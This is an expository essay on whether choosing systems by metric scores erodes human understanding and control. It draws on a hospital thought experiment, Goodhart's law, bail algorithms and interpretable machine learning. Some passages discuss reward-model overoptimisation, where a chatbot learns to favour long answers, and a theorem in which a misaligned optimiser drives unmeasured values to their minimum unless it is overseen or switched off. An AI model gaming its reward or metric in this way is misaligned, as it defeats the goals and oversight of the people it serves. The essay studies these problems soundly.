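# Whether optimising by a metric erodes human understanding and control

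## The question and the argument behind it

People often choose something because it scores well on a stated measure, such as a school for its exam results, a drug for its trial results, or software for its accuracy on test cases. Sometimes nobody can say why the chosen option works. Philosophers, lawyers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether such choices erode people's understanding of what institutions do on their behalf, and their control over it. They also disagree about how much that loss matters when the results are good. The dispute is older than modern AI, but machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, has intensified it.

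A hypothetical hospital must choose between two systems that select treatments for one serious illness. Under System A, 94 of every 100 patients survive, but nobody, including the engineers who built it, can explain its choices. Under System B, 92 survive, and the system bases its choices on reasons that clinicians can check against the patient's chart. For example, it avoids a certain drug when the patient's kidneys are failing. The figures are reliable because the hospital has tried both systems on similar patients for long enough to rule out luck. The systems cost the same, and A shows no sign of getting worse. What reason, if any, does the hospital have to choose B?

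Real hospitals rarely know this much. The case assumes this knowledge to rule out the easiest answer, that A might be making mistakes nobody has noticed. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) points out that a more accurate system does not always leave patients healthier, because doctors may ignore or misread its output. The case counts survivors rather than correct diagnoses so that A's figure includes the effect of what doctors did with its advice.

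### Terms

A metric is a stated measure, usually a number, that people use to judge how good outcomes are. In the hospital it is the share of patients who survive. The goal is what people want from the activity, and the metric may capture only part of it, since patients also want to walk out of the ward and be free of pain. Optimising means searching among possible actions, rules or systems for the one that scores highest on the metric. A's engineers optimised when they let software try many rules and kept the ones that did best on survival.

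A process is opaque when the people concerned cannot follow why it produces its outputs. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, an essay on government by algorithm, Danaher distinguishes opacity from hiddenness, his word for the covert collection and use of people's data. The hospital could tell every patient exactly which data A uses, and A would still be just as opaque. Expertise does not always help. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) says that neither users nor engineers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can survey the steps to an output in real time.

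Understanding is a grasp of how and why something is so. People show it by explaining the thing, applying it to new cases and contesting claims about it. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) add that a community that understands must also keep, over time, the skills to go on without any particular AI system. An explanation is an account of why a process produced an output, or of why the output is correct, and the person who receives it may not understand it. One kind of account can be available without the other. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) defends trust in a model that nobody can explain, provided that somebody can justify it. A's survival record is a justification of a sort, but it is the same for every patient and gives no reason to choose a particular drug for a particular patient.

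People have meaningful control when a system responds to their relevant reasons and an informed person can answer for what it does. If a patient refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds, a hospital with meaningful control over A can ensure that A responds to that refusal, and some doctor can answer for the treatment that follows. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists weaker control, unpredictability and lower trust among the basic risks of opacity. Control over ends, by contrast, is the power to decide and revise what the hospital pursues.

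### Two complaints that critics run together

One complaint against A is that its metric doesn't fully capture the goal. A might keep more patients alive by choosing drastic operations that leave some of them bedridden, a harm that the survival figure doesn't measure. This familiar complaint is closely related to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. The obvious remedy is a better metric.

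The other complaint applies even if the metric is perfect. Suppose the hospital measured everything that patients want from treatment, and A still scored higher. The patients would recover, but nobody would know why they got one drug and not another. To isolate this complaint, Heidari and Mohseni suppose that AI already does the main work of science better than human researchers, with fewer errors, less bias and less wasted effort, and then ask why people should still do science. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* applies the complaint to politics, arguing that a statistically optimal decision can still be unjust if no one can explain it, contest it or answer for it.

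Whether someone can make the second complaint depends on what they think makes a decision acceptable. Danaher writes about legitimacy, the property that gives a public process the right to impose its decisions. Pure instrumentalists judge legitimacy by results alone, so they can object to lost reasons only by showing that the loss will lead to worse results later, which makes the complaint a prediction. Pure proceduralists judge it by how people reach the decision, including whether those affected can follow the process and take part. Danaher prefers a mixture because either pure view can justify too much. If only results counted, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty made its verdicts more accurate, while a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions would be legitimate on a purely procedural view.

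### The six claims

The argument that optimising by a metric erodes understanding and control runs as follows.

1. A metric leaves out part of what people want.
2. Choosing by score alone favours processes that people cannot follow.
3. Understanding is worth having even when the answers are right.
4. Relying on answers that come without reasons reduces people's understanding.
5. Without understanding, people lose meaningful control of decisions and of ends, and those affected lose reasons that the decision-makers owe them.
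6. Adding understanding and control to the metric does not make good the loss.

Claims 2 and 4 are empirical, so studies can provide direct evidence about them. Claim 3 is about value, and claim 5 is partly empirical and partly about value. Claim 1 is part of the complaint about missed goals, but it also supports the rest of the argument, because understanding and control may be among the things that a metric leaves out. The natural response is to add them to the metric, and claim 6 is meant to rule that out.

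Some of the claims can be true even if others are false. If claim 4 is false, for example, the hospital can use A for years and its doctors will understand the illness as well as ever, though they will not know A's reasons. If claims 3 and 5 are false, the doctors may understand less without that being a problem.

### Three senses of "erode"

An ability can erode in three ways, all of which could happen at the hospital. A consultant who treated this illness well for twenty years may lose the ability after five years of accepting A's choices. A trainee who starts after A is introduced may never acquire it. A third doctor may keep the ability but stop using it. She could still work out the treatment without A, but while A is running she glances at the screen and approves A's choice.

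Medical writers have names for the first two. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls the loss of an existing ability deskilling and the failure to form one never-skilling. Greengrass also uses mis-skilling for clinicians who absorb a tool's errors into their own reasoning. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares never-skilling to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. The nearest term for a doctor keeping an ability but not using it is "cognitive surrender", which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) takes from the researchers Shaw and Nave. It means adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. Someone who uses a calculator for the arithmetic but still works through the problem themselves has only offloaded a step. The term is an imperfect fit because the same paper associates surrender with students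 retaining less of what they studied, so leaving an ability unused may be the start of losing it.

Each sense needs its own test. Researchers can look for loss by testing the same doctor before and after she starts using A. To find an ability never acquired, they have to compare trainees at the same stage who learned with and without A. Neither test will catch disuse, because the doctor who signs without thinking still passes when examined. Only a record of her ordinary work with A would show it. Control can also fall into disuse, since a hospital board may have a written power to suspend A that nobody has considered using for years.

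### What would count against each claim

A single counterexample would refute Claim 1 as a universal claim. It would have to be a metric so close to the goal that nobody who cared about the activity could describe a high score they would regret. Money may be such a metric for a gambler who wants nothing else. Hospitals are not much like that gambler, so Claim 1 could be false as a universal claim and still apply to most of what people care about.

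Claim 2 is harder to defend. It fails if the best-scoring process is usually one that people can follow, or if they can have such a process with little loss of performance. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that the performance people give up for an explainable model is often small, and that the extent of technical opacity depends on which algorithm the decision-makers choose. Hatherley and colleagues report a stronger view from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly where the data are structured and their features naturally meaningful, as is common in medicine. If she is right about this illness, there is a System C that matches A's survival rate and gives reasons as B does, and the hospital has not looked for it. The example uses a gap of two patients in a hundred to make the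 choice hard, so the gap should not be taken as typical.

No experiment will settle claim 3. A case where we had right answers without understanding, and on reflection nothing seemed to be missing, would count against it. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) holds that something would be missing, because theories that people grasp let scientists argue about them, extend them and know when they break. A sceptic can reply that knowing when a theory breaks matters only for getting right answers in future, and that understanding is then a kind of insurance, worth less as the answers become more reliable. To defeat the claim, the sceptic has to show that every reason for valuing understanding reduces to insurance. Heidari and Mohseni think two reasons do not: its worth as an achievement and its part in a society's power to govern itself.

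Testing claim 4 requires evidence that follows people over time. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews studies that measure people once and associate heavier AI use with weaker critical thinking, but it notes that they do not establish a decline in skill. People who think less critically may rely on AI more. The useful test is how people perform once the tool is taken away. The same review cites an OECD synthesis in which several studies found that people performed better while they had generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes a disadvantage, once they lost it. Greengrass proposes measuring how clinicians later perform without AI. If doctors who had worked with A for years then did as well alone as colleagues who had never used it, claim 4 would fail for them, at least as a claim about lost abilities. The claim would also be weaker if they had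 replaced one skill with another equally useful one, and *AI as Part of Self* (2026) points out that tools for memory and calculation have often reorganised mental work without causing decline. The hospital would still need to know whether the new skills let its doctors challenge A.

Claim 5 has two halves, and either could be false alone. The half about control is false if people can steer, correct and answer for a process they cannot follow. *Inscrutable processes* (2021) gives this possibility some support. It defends "mere conformity", which means following a process's directions without understanding what justifies them, on the ground that people who divide up deliberation accomplish more than any of them could alone. In contrast, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that continued reliance wears down the skills overseers need, so any truth in claim 4 supports claim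 5.

The half about reasons fails if the hospital owes the patients nothing more once it has told them A's record and offered them a second opinion. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that even accurate outcomes look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why a system acted. That argument concerns how decisions look to people, which is a separate question from what the hospital owes them. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only where it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. On that view, a defender of claim 5 must say which right or obligation is violated.

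Claim 6 applies claim 1 to the repair. Suppose the hospital tests its clinicians' reasoning every year and has its engineers optimise for both survival and test scores. Claim 6 predicts that the clinicians will be good at the test. It is wrong if they turn out to be good at things the test never covered, such as noticing that a new kind of patient has started to arrive.

### The case for System A

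Of every hundred patients, six die under A and eight under B, so a hospital that picks B accepts a third more deaths. If it treats 5,000 such patients a year, about a hundred more die than would under A, and a clinician's understanding of B's reasons doesn't help any of them. A patient who had to choose on arrival, knowing only the two death rates, would have every reason to choose A.

On this view, A would also not be the first thing medicine has relied on without fully understanding it. Hatherley and colleagues, who reject the view, describe the examples used to support it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Human experts are opaque too, since people often mistake their own motives and invent good reasons afterwards. Someone who accepts an experienced doctor's hunch but refuses A may be applying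 a double standard. On this view, a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice", a phrase that Hatherley and colleagues quote in order to answer it.

Their answer, that accuracy does not guarantee better health, does not apply here because the hospital counted survivors. Anyone who would still choose B has to argue either that understanding is worth some lives or that the two survival figures leave out something about the future. The second is easier to defend. Heidari and Mohseni observe that present accuracy does not guarantee accuracy in new domains. A hospital whose staff have forgotten how to treat the illness will be poorly prepared when the illness changes.

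One can also accept the six claims and still choose A, because they do not imply that what the hospital loses by using A outweighs two lives in a hundred. Heidari and Mohseni take roughly this position on new treatments. They would let doctors use a treatment that works, have scientists record it as verified but not yet understood, and pay for research into why it works. They admit that some cost remains, because money spent explaining a treatment that already works cannot be spent on finding the next one.

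## Metrics and what they leave out

The case for System A depends on trusting a score over the reasoning of people who know the patients. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually matched or beaten the experts. Anyone who defends claim 1, that a metric leaves out part of what people want, has to explain why choosing by a metric has so often worked.

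### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. The experts read each file and made a judgement, while the formulas combined the same facts in a fixed way. The experts never did better. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested linear formulas, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. They picked the weights at random, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction, and the formulas still tended to beat the experts.

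Later reviews found that formulas had a steady but not huge advantage over human judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners spanning 56 years and describes statistical methods as only somewhat more accurate.

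The formulas often needed people to supply their inputs. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, drew on 136 studies and counted interviewers' ratings among the data a formula may combine. The experts were weak at weighing facts against each other, but they may still have been the only people able to collect them. The studies also compared the predictions of expert and formula with the same recorded outcome, such as a return to prison, so a win for the formula means that it predicted the record better. Such a comparison can't settle whether the record captured what the parole board wanted.

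### The bail study

One later study tried to settle the question. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases and asked what would have happened if it had made the decisions.

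Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which gave the researchers a partial way around this problem. Lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, so the people a lenient judge releases include some whom a strict judge would have jailed, and how they behaved after release is on record. The algorithm can jail the riskiest of the people the lenient judge released until as many are in jail as under the strict judge, and the researchers can then compare how much crime remains. In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

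Kleinberg and colleagues saw that claim 1 might undo this result, because judges may care about things that the algorithm does not predict, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequality, and may have been giving up some accuracy for their sake. When the researchers checked, they found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. The metric left out at least two things people wanted and apparently harmed neither. But the check covers only omissions that somebody thought of and that the data recorded, and a court file does not show, for example, whether a defendant felt that the judge had listened to her.

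Later work has been mixed. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports that the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the New York City judges he studied make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, mentions that a model trained only to imitate judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model's estimates of risk are no better than the judges', so its advantage presumably comes from treating like cases alike. This would also help explain why Dawes and Corrigan's random weights worked.

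*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a trial that randomly varied whether a judge saw a pretrial risk tool's recommendations. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the tool's score, or with a large language model, would have made them less accurate. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. That comparison may overstate the workers' ability. According to *Man and machine*, participants in laboratory studies learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback.

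These findings are compatible if the algorithms differ in quality, as they surely do. A good algorithm can predict a recorded outcome better than most judges, but a court still has to find out whether the algorithm it buys is a good one.

### How a metric and its goal come apart

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it "becomes a target", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in the 1990s. Goodhart's remark was about governments that try to steer an economy using a relationship seen in past data, while Strathern's version applies to any measure but doesn't explain why the measure stops being good.

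Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four reasons why optimising a metric can fail to achieve the goal it stands for. The simplest, which they call regressional, is that no measure is exact, so anyone who selects for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good, but not as good as their height suggests.

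A short calculation shows how large the disappointment can be. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best estimate of the true value is then the score multiplied by true value's share of the total variance, which is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. A candidate who scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and one who scores 2 has an expected true value of 1, so it still makes sense to pick the top scorer. On average, the buyer gets half the score and can allow for that in advance. *Embedded Agency* therefore treats this as the easiest variant to deal with, although Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid it. The hospital in the opening case ruled it out by testing A for long enough.

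El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of heavy optimisation depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. If such gaps are not rare enough, they account for most of the highest scores. Raising the score can then be useless for the goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful to it, which they call the strong form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming that the gap is independent of the goal.

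The extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when optimisation pushes a metric into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for. Its readings may predict wind damage well in ordinary weather but poorly in a hurricane. This is harder to allow for than noise because the ordinary readings don't show where the relationship will change.

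In the causal variant, the metric and the goal are correlated only because something else produces both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses reward models, programs that learn to score a chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to favour length, and a chatbot trained on its scores will then write longer answers that are no better.

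The adversarial variant involves other people, who have their own goals. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) describes how the American bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a measure of lasting customer relationships. The bank put intense pressure on staff to raise the number, and they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. The social scientist Donald Campbell had argued that the more heavily a society relies on a social statistic for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

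This helps to explain why formulas did well in Meehl's comparisons. The researchers tested them on cases much like the ones already on file, and people on parole weren't trying to score well on a formula. A metric is much more likely to become unreliable when a bank pays its staff by it than when it is only used to predict outcomes under such conditions, because the staff have a reason to aim for a good score.

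### What happens to the things nobody measures

A metric can also do harm when it is measured without error and nobody games it. Suppose a hospital has 10 units of nursing time and spends *a* units on keeping patients alive and *b* on helping them walk again. Patients' welfare is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit spent on either goal does less good than the one before. An even split gives the highest possible welfare, √5 + √5, or about 4.47. If the managers measure only *a*, they will put all 10 units there, and welfare will be √10, or about 3.16.

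Suppose the hospital starts with *a* at 2 and *b* at 8, where welfare is 4.24. As the managers move nurses towards survival, welfare rises until *a* reaches 5, then falls back to 4.24 when *a* reaches 8. Moving the final unit alone lowers welfare by 0.84. The measured quantity rises throughout. An early review would have correctly found that managing by the metric was making patients better off.

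Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. Their model has a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that optimises a metric based on only some of them. The proof needs the following assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and more of any attribute uses up more of a limited resource.
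- Both the person's welfare and the use of the resource change smoothly, without sudden jumps.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The metric always rises with the attributes it includes, and the machine continues until it has pushed the metric as high as it will go.

If the world settles into a final state under these conditions, every attribute that the metric omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resource on a measured attribute and raise the score.

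Ending at the floor is not always a disaster. In the nursing example, the loss stops at 3.16 because *b* can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns losses without such a limit. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of welfare, however low, the machine will end with welfare at or below that level if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers put in the metric, as long as they leave at least one out.

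The theorem assumes that a metric leaves something out and works out what follows, so it does not show that claim 1 is true. It also assumes that the measured and unmeasured attributes compete for the same resource and that the optimising never stops. The simulated bail policy met neither condition. The algorithm sorted a fixed set of defendants once, and violent crime fell along with other crime. Claim 1 is probably true of nearly every metric that a public institution uses, but it is weak on its own. An omission does serious harm when the omitted attribute competes with the measured one and the optimising continues.

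### Why institutions prefer what they can count

Institutions often have good reasons to keep optimising by a metric. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. It developed stricter rules for calculating costs and benefits as railways, electricity companies, rival agencies and other powerful opponents challenged its projects. An official who can point to a calculation does not have to ask anyone to trust her judgement. Porter found that groups with secure authority, which had less need of this defence, often preferred discretion. His account complicates the argument against metrics, because outsiders can check a published figure more easily than an expert's hunch, and this can give the public more control.

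James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) gives a different reason. States simplify what they govern so that they can tax and manage it from a distance. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, retells his best-known example, German scientific forestry in the eighteenth century. To produce more timber and measure it more easily, foresters planted trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production and revenue rose, and other countries copied the method. The damage took several generations to become visible. The soil deteriorated because the new forests lacked the varied plants and leaf litter that had fed it, and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. Foresters had to add fertiliser and bring back birds and insects artificially.

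The forest example is worse than the nursing one because leaf litter helped to produce the timber, whereas walking and survival only competed for nurses. Even a forester who cared only about timber, and so thought the metric complete, had a reason to care about leaf litter. Schmer-Galunder concludes that optimising complex systems around narrow metrics destroys the conditions that sustain them. One forest is too little evidence for so general a rule, and a method that raised yields for generations was not an obvious mistake at the time. Scott's foresters also knew that they were counting wood, whereas in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value capture", people come to rely on a simplified outside measure in reasoning about what matters, as can happen with rankings at a law school.

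### Knowing why a metric works

The main link between claim 1 and the rest of the argument is that someone who knows why a metric tracks a goal also knows something about when it will stop doing so. A forester who understood how leaf litter feeds the soil could have worried about the new forests while yields were still rising. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this week, when he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows that the injury will probably keep him at home will set the prediction aside.

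Experts see far more exceptions to an algorithm's predictions than there are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who can override an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

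The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently by using relevant facts that it did not have. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

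So at least in this court, most people who think they know when to depart from a formula are wrong. That weakens the case for letting every expert act on her own understanding, but it does not quite refute the link. Angelova and colleagues judged the overrides by misconduct, which is also what the algorithm predicts. Their study could therefore show that a judge was bad at predicting misconduct, but not whether she would notice if misconduct had become the wrong thing to count.

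A second metric can often show when the first has gone wrong, so a defender of metrics may argue that nobody needs to understand anything for this purpose. Measuring *b* as well as *a* would solve the nursing problem completely, and Kleinberg and colleagues used figures on violent crime and race in this way. A second metric works best if nobody optimises for it. The hospital could record how far patients walk six months after treatment and keep the figure from A's engineers, so that they could not train A on it. If survival kept rising while walking got worse, the managers would know something was wrong without knowing how A worked.

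The reply is weaker when nobody knows what to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a content-recommendation website whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers can include two of these in the metric, and total welfare eventually falls whichever two they choose. Changing the metric over time works better. In the nursing example, managers who measured *a* until it reached 5 and then stopped would get the best result. But the version of this remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse requires a person who watches the whole state of the world, knows which attributes matter most at that moment, and can act before the machine has changed too much. It also assumes that the machine wastes nothing. Without that assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the machine off at once.

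Thomas describes a case that shows what someone who knows the subject contributes. Researchers looked at which facts in patients' medical records best predicted a future stroke. The strongest predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor for stroke. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, and people who see doctors often are more likely to be diagnosed, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. Testing its accuracy on more records of the same kind would not have revealed this error. Brain scans of a random sample of people would have, but the reason to order them came from knowing what causes strokes.

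A second metric can therefore replace much of the routine monitoring, but somebody still has to choose it and decide what to do when the two metrics conflict. At the hospital, that person would need to know a lot about recovery from the illness, but not how A works. One or two such people might be enough for the hospital.

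## Opacity and whether seeking the best score produces it

People can oversee System A without knowing how it works, but it still matters why nobody knows. According to Claim 2, the reason is that the hospital chose A by score alone, which favours processes that people cannot follow. The claim could be wrong about A if A is opaque for reasons unrelated to its score, or if an equally good system that people can follow exists but nobody looked for it.

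### Why people cannot follow a process

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of computing, described three sources of opacity in machine learning. A company or government may keep its system secret. The people affected may lack the training to read it. Or the system may be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that training isn't enough. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a lack of training, but neither helps much with a network of a billion numbers that no engineer chose.

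*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that experts can also run out of time, because engineers may retrain and replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. It distinguishes such practical limits from opacity in principle, such as when a system rewrites its own program while running and nobody can tell afterwards which code was in use.

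The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulation, defined opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they don't then know all the elements of it that bear on whether to trust the result. Crooked Timber treats this as a trade-off between the quality of an output and the effort of checking the steps behind it. Physicists accepted such a trade-off when they used Monte Carlo simulations, which rely on very many random trials, even where they couldn't in practice inspect the process. A's engineers might be able to trace one treatment decision in six months, but the patient needs the treatment today.

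In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three parts of a computation that people may need to see: the algorithm, its realisation in code, and the program's run on a particular machine with particular data. Someone can know the first two and still be wrong about the third. Rudin (2018) gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The risk tool COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Publishing the algorithm and the code would not reveal which defendants had a wrong score.

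### The selection argument

Suppose that A's engineers had 1,000 candidate systems, and that each had an independent 5% chance of being comprehensible to clinicians, whatever its score. The top scorer would then have a 5% chance of being comprehensible, but there would be about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that at least one of the top 50 was. An engineer who considered only the top scorer would usually end up with an incomprehensible system when she could have found a comprehensible one among the next 49.

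How much she would give up depends on how widely the scores are spread. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 systems will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. About 50 of the systems are comprehensible, and the best of those will on average be 2.25 above it. Choosing a comprehensible system would therefore lower the expected score by about one standard deviation. That loss is small if the candidates' survival rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 patients in a hundred, but it equals the whole gap between A and B if the standard deviation is two patients in a hundred.

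This calculation doesn't show that choosing by score favours opacity, because comprehensible systems are 5% of the candidates and get the top score 5% of the time. A is opaque because nearly everything the engineers tried was opaque. Claim 2 depends on a further premise, that comprehensible systems tend to score worse. Even a modest difference in scores would then matter a lot at the top of the list. If comprehensible systems score one standard deviation lower on average, the chance that the winner is comprehensible falls from 5% to about 0.1%, and the chance of finding at least one comprehensible system in the top 50 falls from 92% to about 20%.

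### Near-best models

Rudin's work is mostly an attack on that premise. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f, meaning some measure of its errors, let f* be the model with the lowest loss, and let ε be the extra loss that someone is willing to accept. The near-best models are then

{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}.

If the hospital's loss is deaths per hundred patients and A is the best model, B is near-best when ε is 2 but not when ε is 1. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls the set of near-best models the Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of one crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the film's title for his observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well.

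*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which at least one near-best model must be simple. It treats models as points in a space, with similar models close together. Suppose every complex model is within a distance δ of a simple one. If the set of near-best models is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, then the simple model closest to the ball's centre is inside the ball and is therefore near-best. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends the reasoning to several balls. If four fit in the set without overlapping, there are at least four simple near-best models.

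The set is likely to be large when outcomes are noisy. A patient's survival depends partly on chance, so no model can predict it perfectly, and many different models may come about equally close to the best possible accuracy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes this argument but warns that it may not hold to the same extent for problems without noise. The answer to a sum, for example, doesn't depend on chance. The argument also depends on simple models being able to approximate complex ones. This is plausible for a table of ages, blood tests and diagnoses, but nobody has a short list of rules that comes close to a large language model at answering questions.

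The evidence that interpretable models can match opaque ones on tabular data is fairly good. Rudin reports that three rules, based mainly on age and number of past crimes, predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS is easy to match, though, since untrained online workers also did so. Her work on electrical failures in New York City is more persuasive. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the team could read the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

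Other studies find that readable models lose little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque combinations of models were slightly more accurate than readable models, and a public policy study that found no direct trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched opaque models on two datasets and did slightly worse than two of them on a third. Readable models can also require more computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for sparse models take significantly longer to train.

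So for data like a hospital's, comprehensible systems probably score a little worse on average, but the gap is often small enough that searching for a System C would be worthwhile. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images, but she thinks engineers can build some interpretability into it without losing accuracy.

### The pneumonia case

In the 1990s American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as riskier than one who survived. A neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, scored 0.77.

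Another system, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

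Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact, plus terms for some pairs of facts, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. On records of 14,199 patients it had an AUC of about 0.86, while random forests, an opaque method that averages many decision trees, had about 0.85. The asthma pattern appeared again, but now a doctor could see and remove it. In the 1990s the researchers had given up 0.09 of AUC for a model they could read, but in 2015 they had a readable model with no loss of AUC compared with random forests.

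The case is often cited as proof that people need to understand a model before they use it. A trial like the hospital's trial of A would also have exposed the problem, but only through the deaths of asthmatic patients sent home. Doctors found the problem before anyone died because they could read the model and knew enough about asthma to distrust the rule.

### Opacity as a choice

Rudin offers a commercial explanation for why institutions buy opaque models even when readable ones do nearly as well. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if courts could use three published rules instead. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, argues more generally that deliberate secrecy is the most consequential kind of opacity, and that those who choose it often benefit from it.

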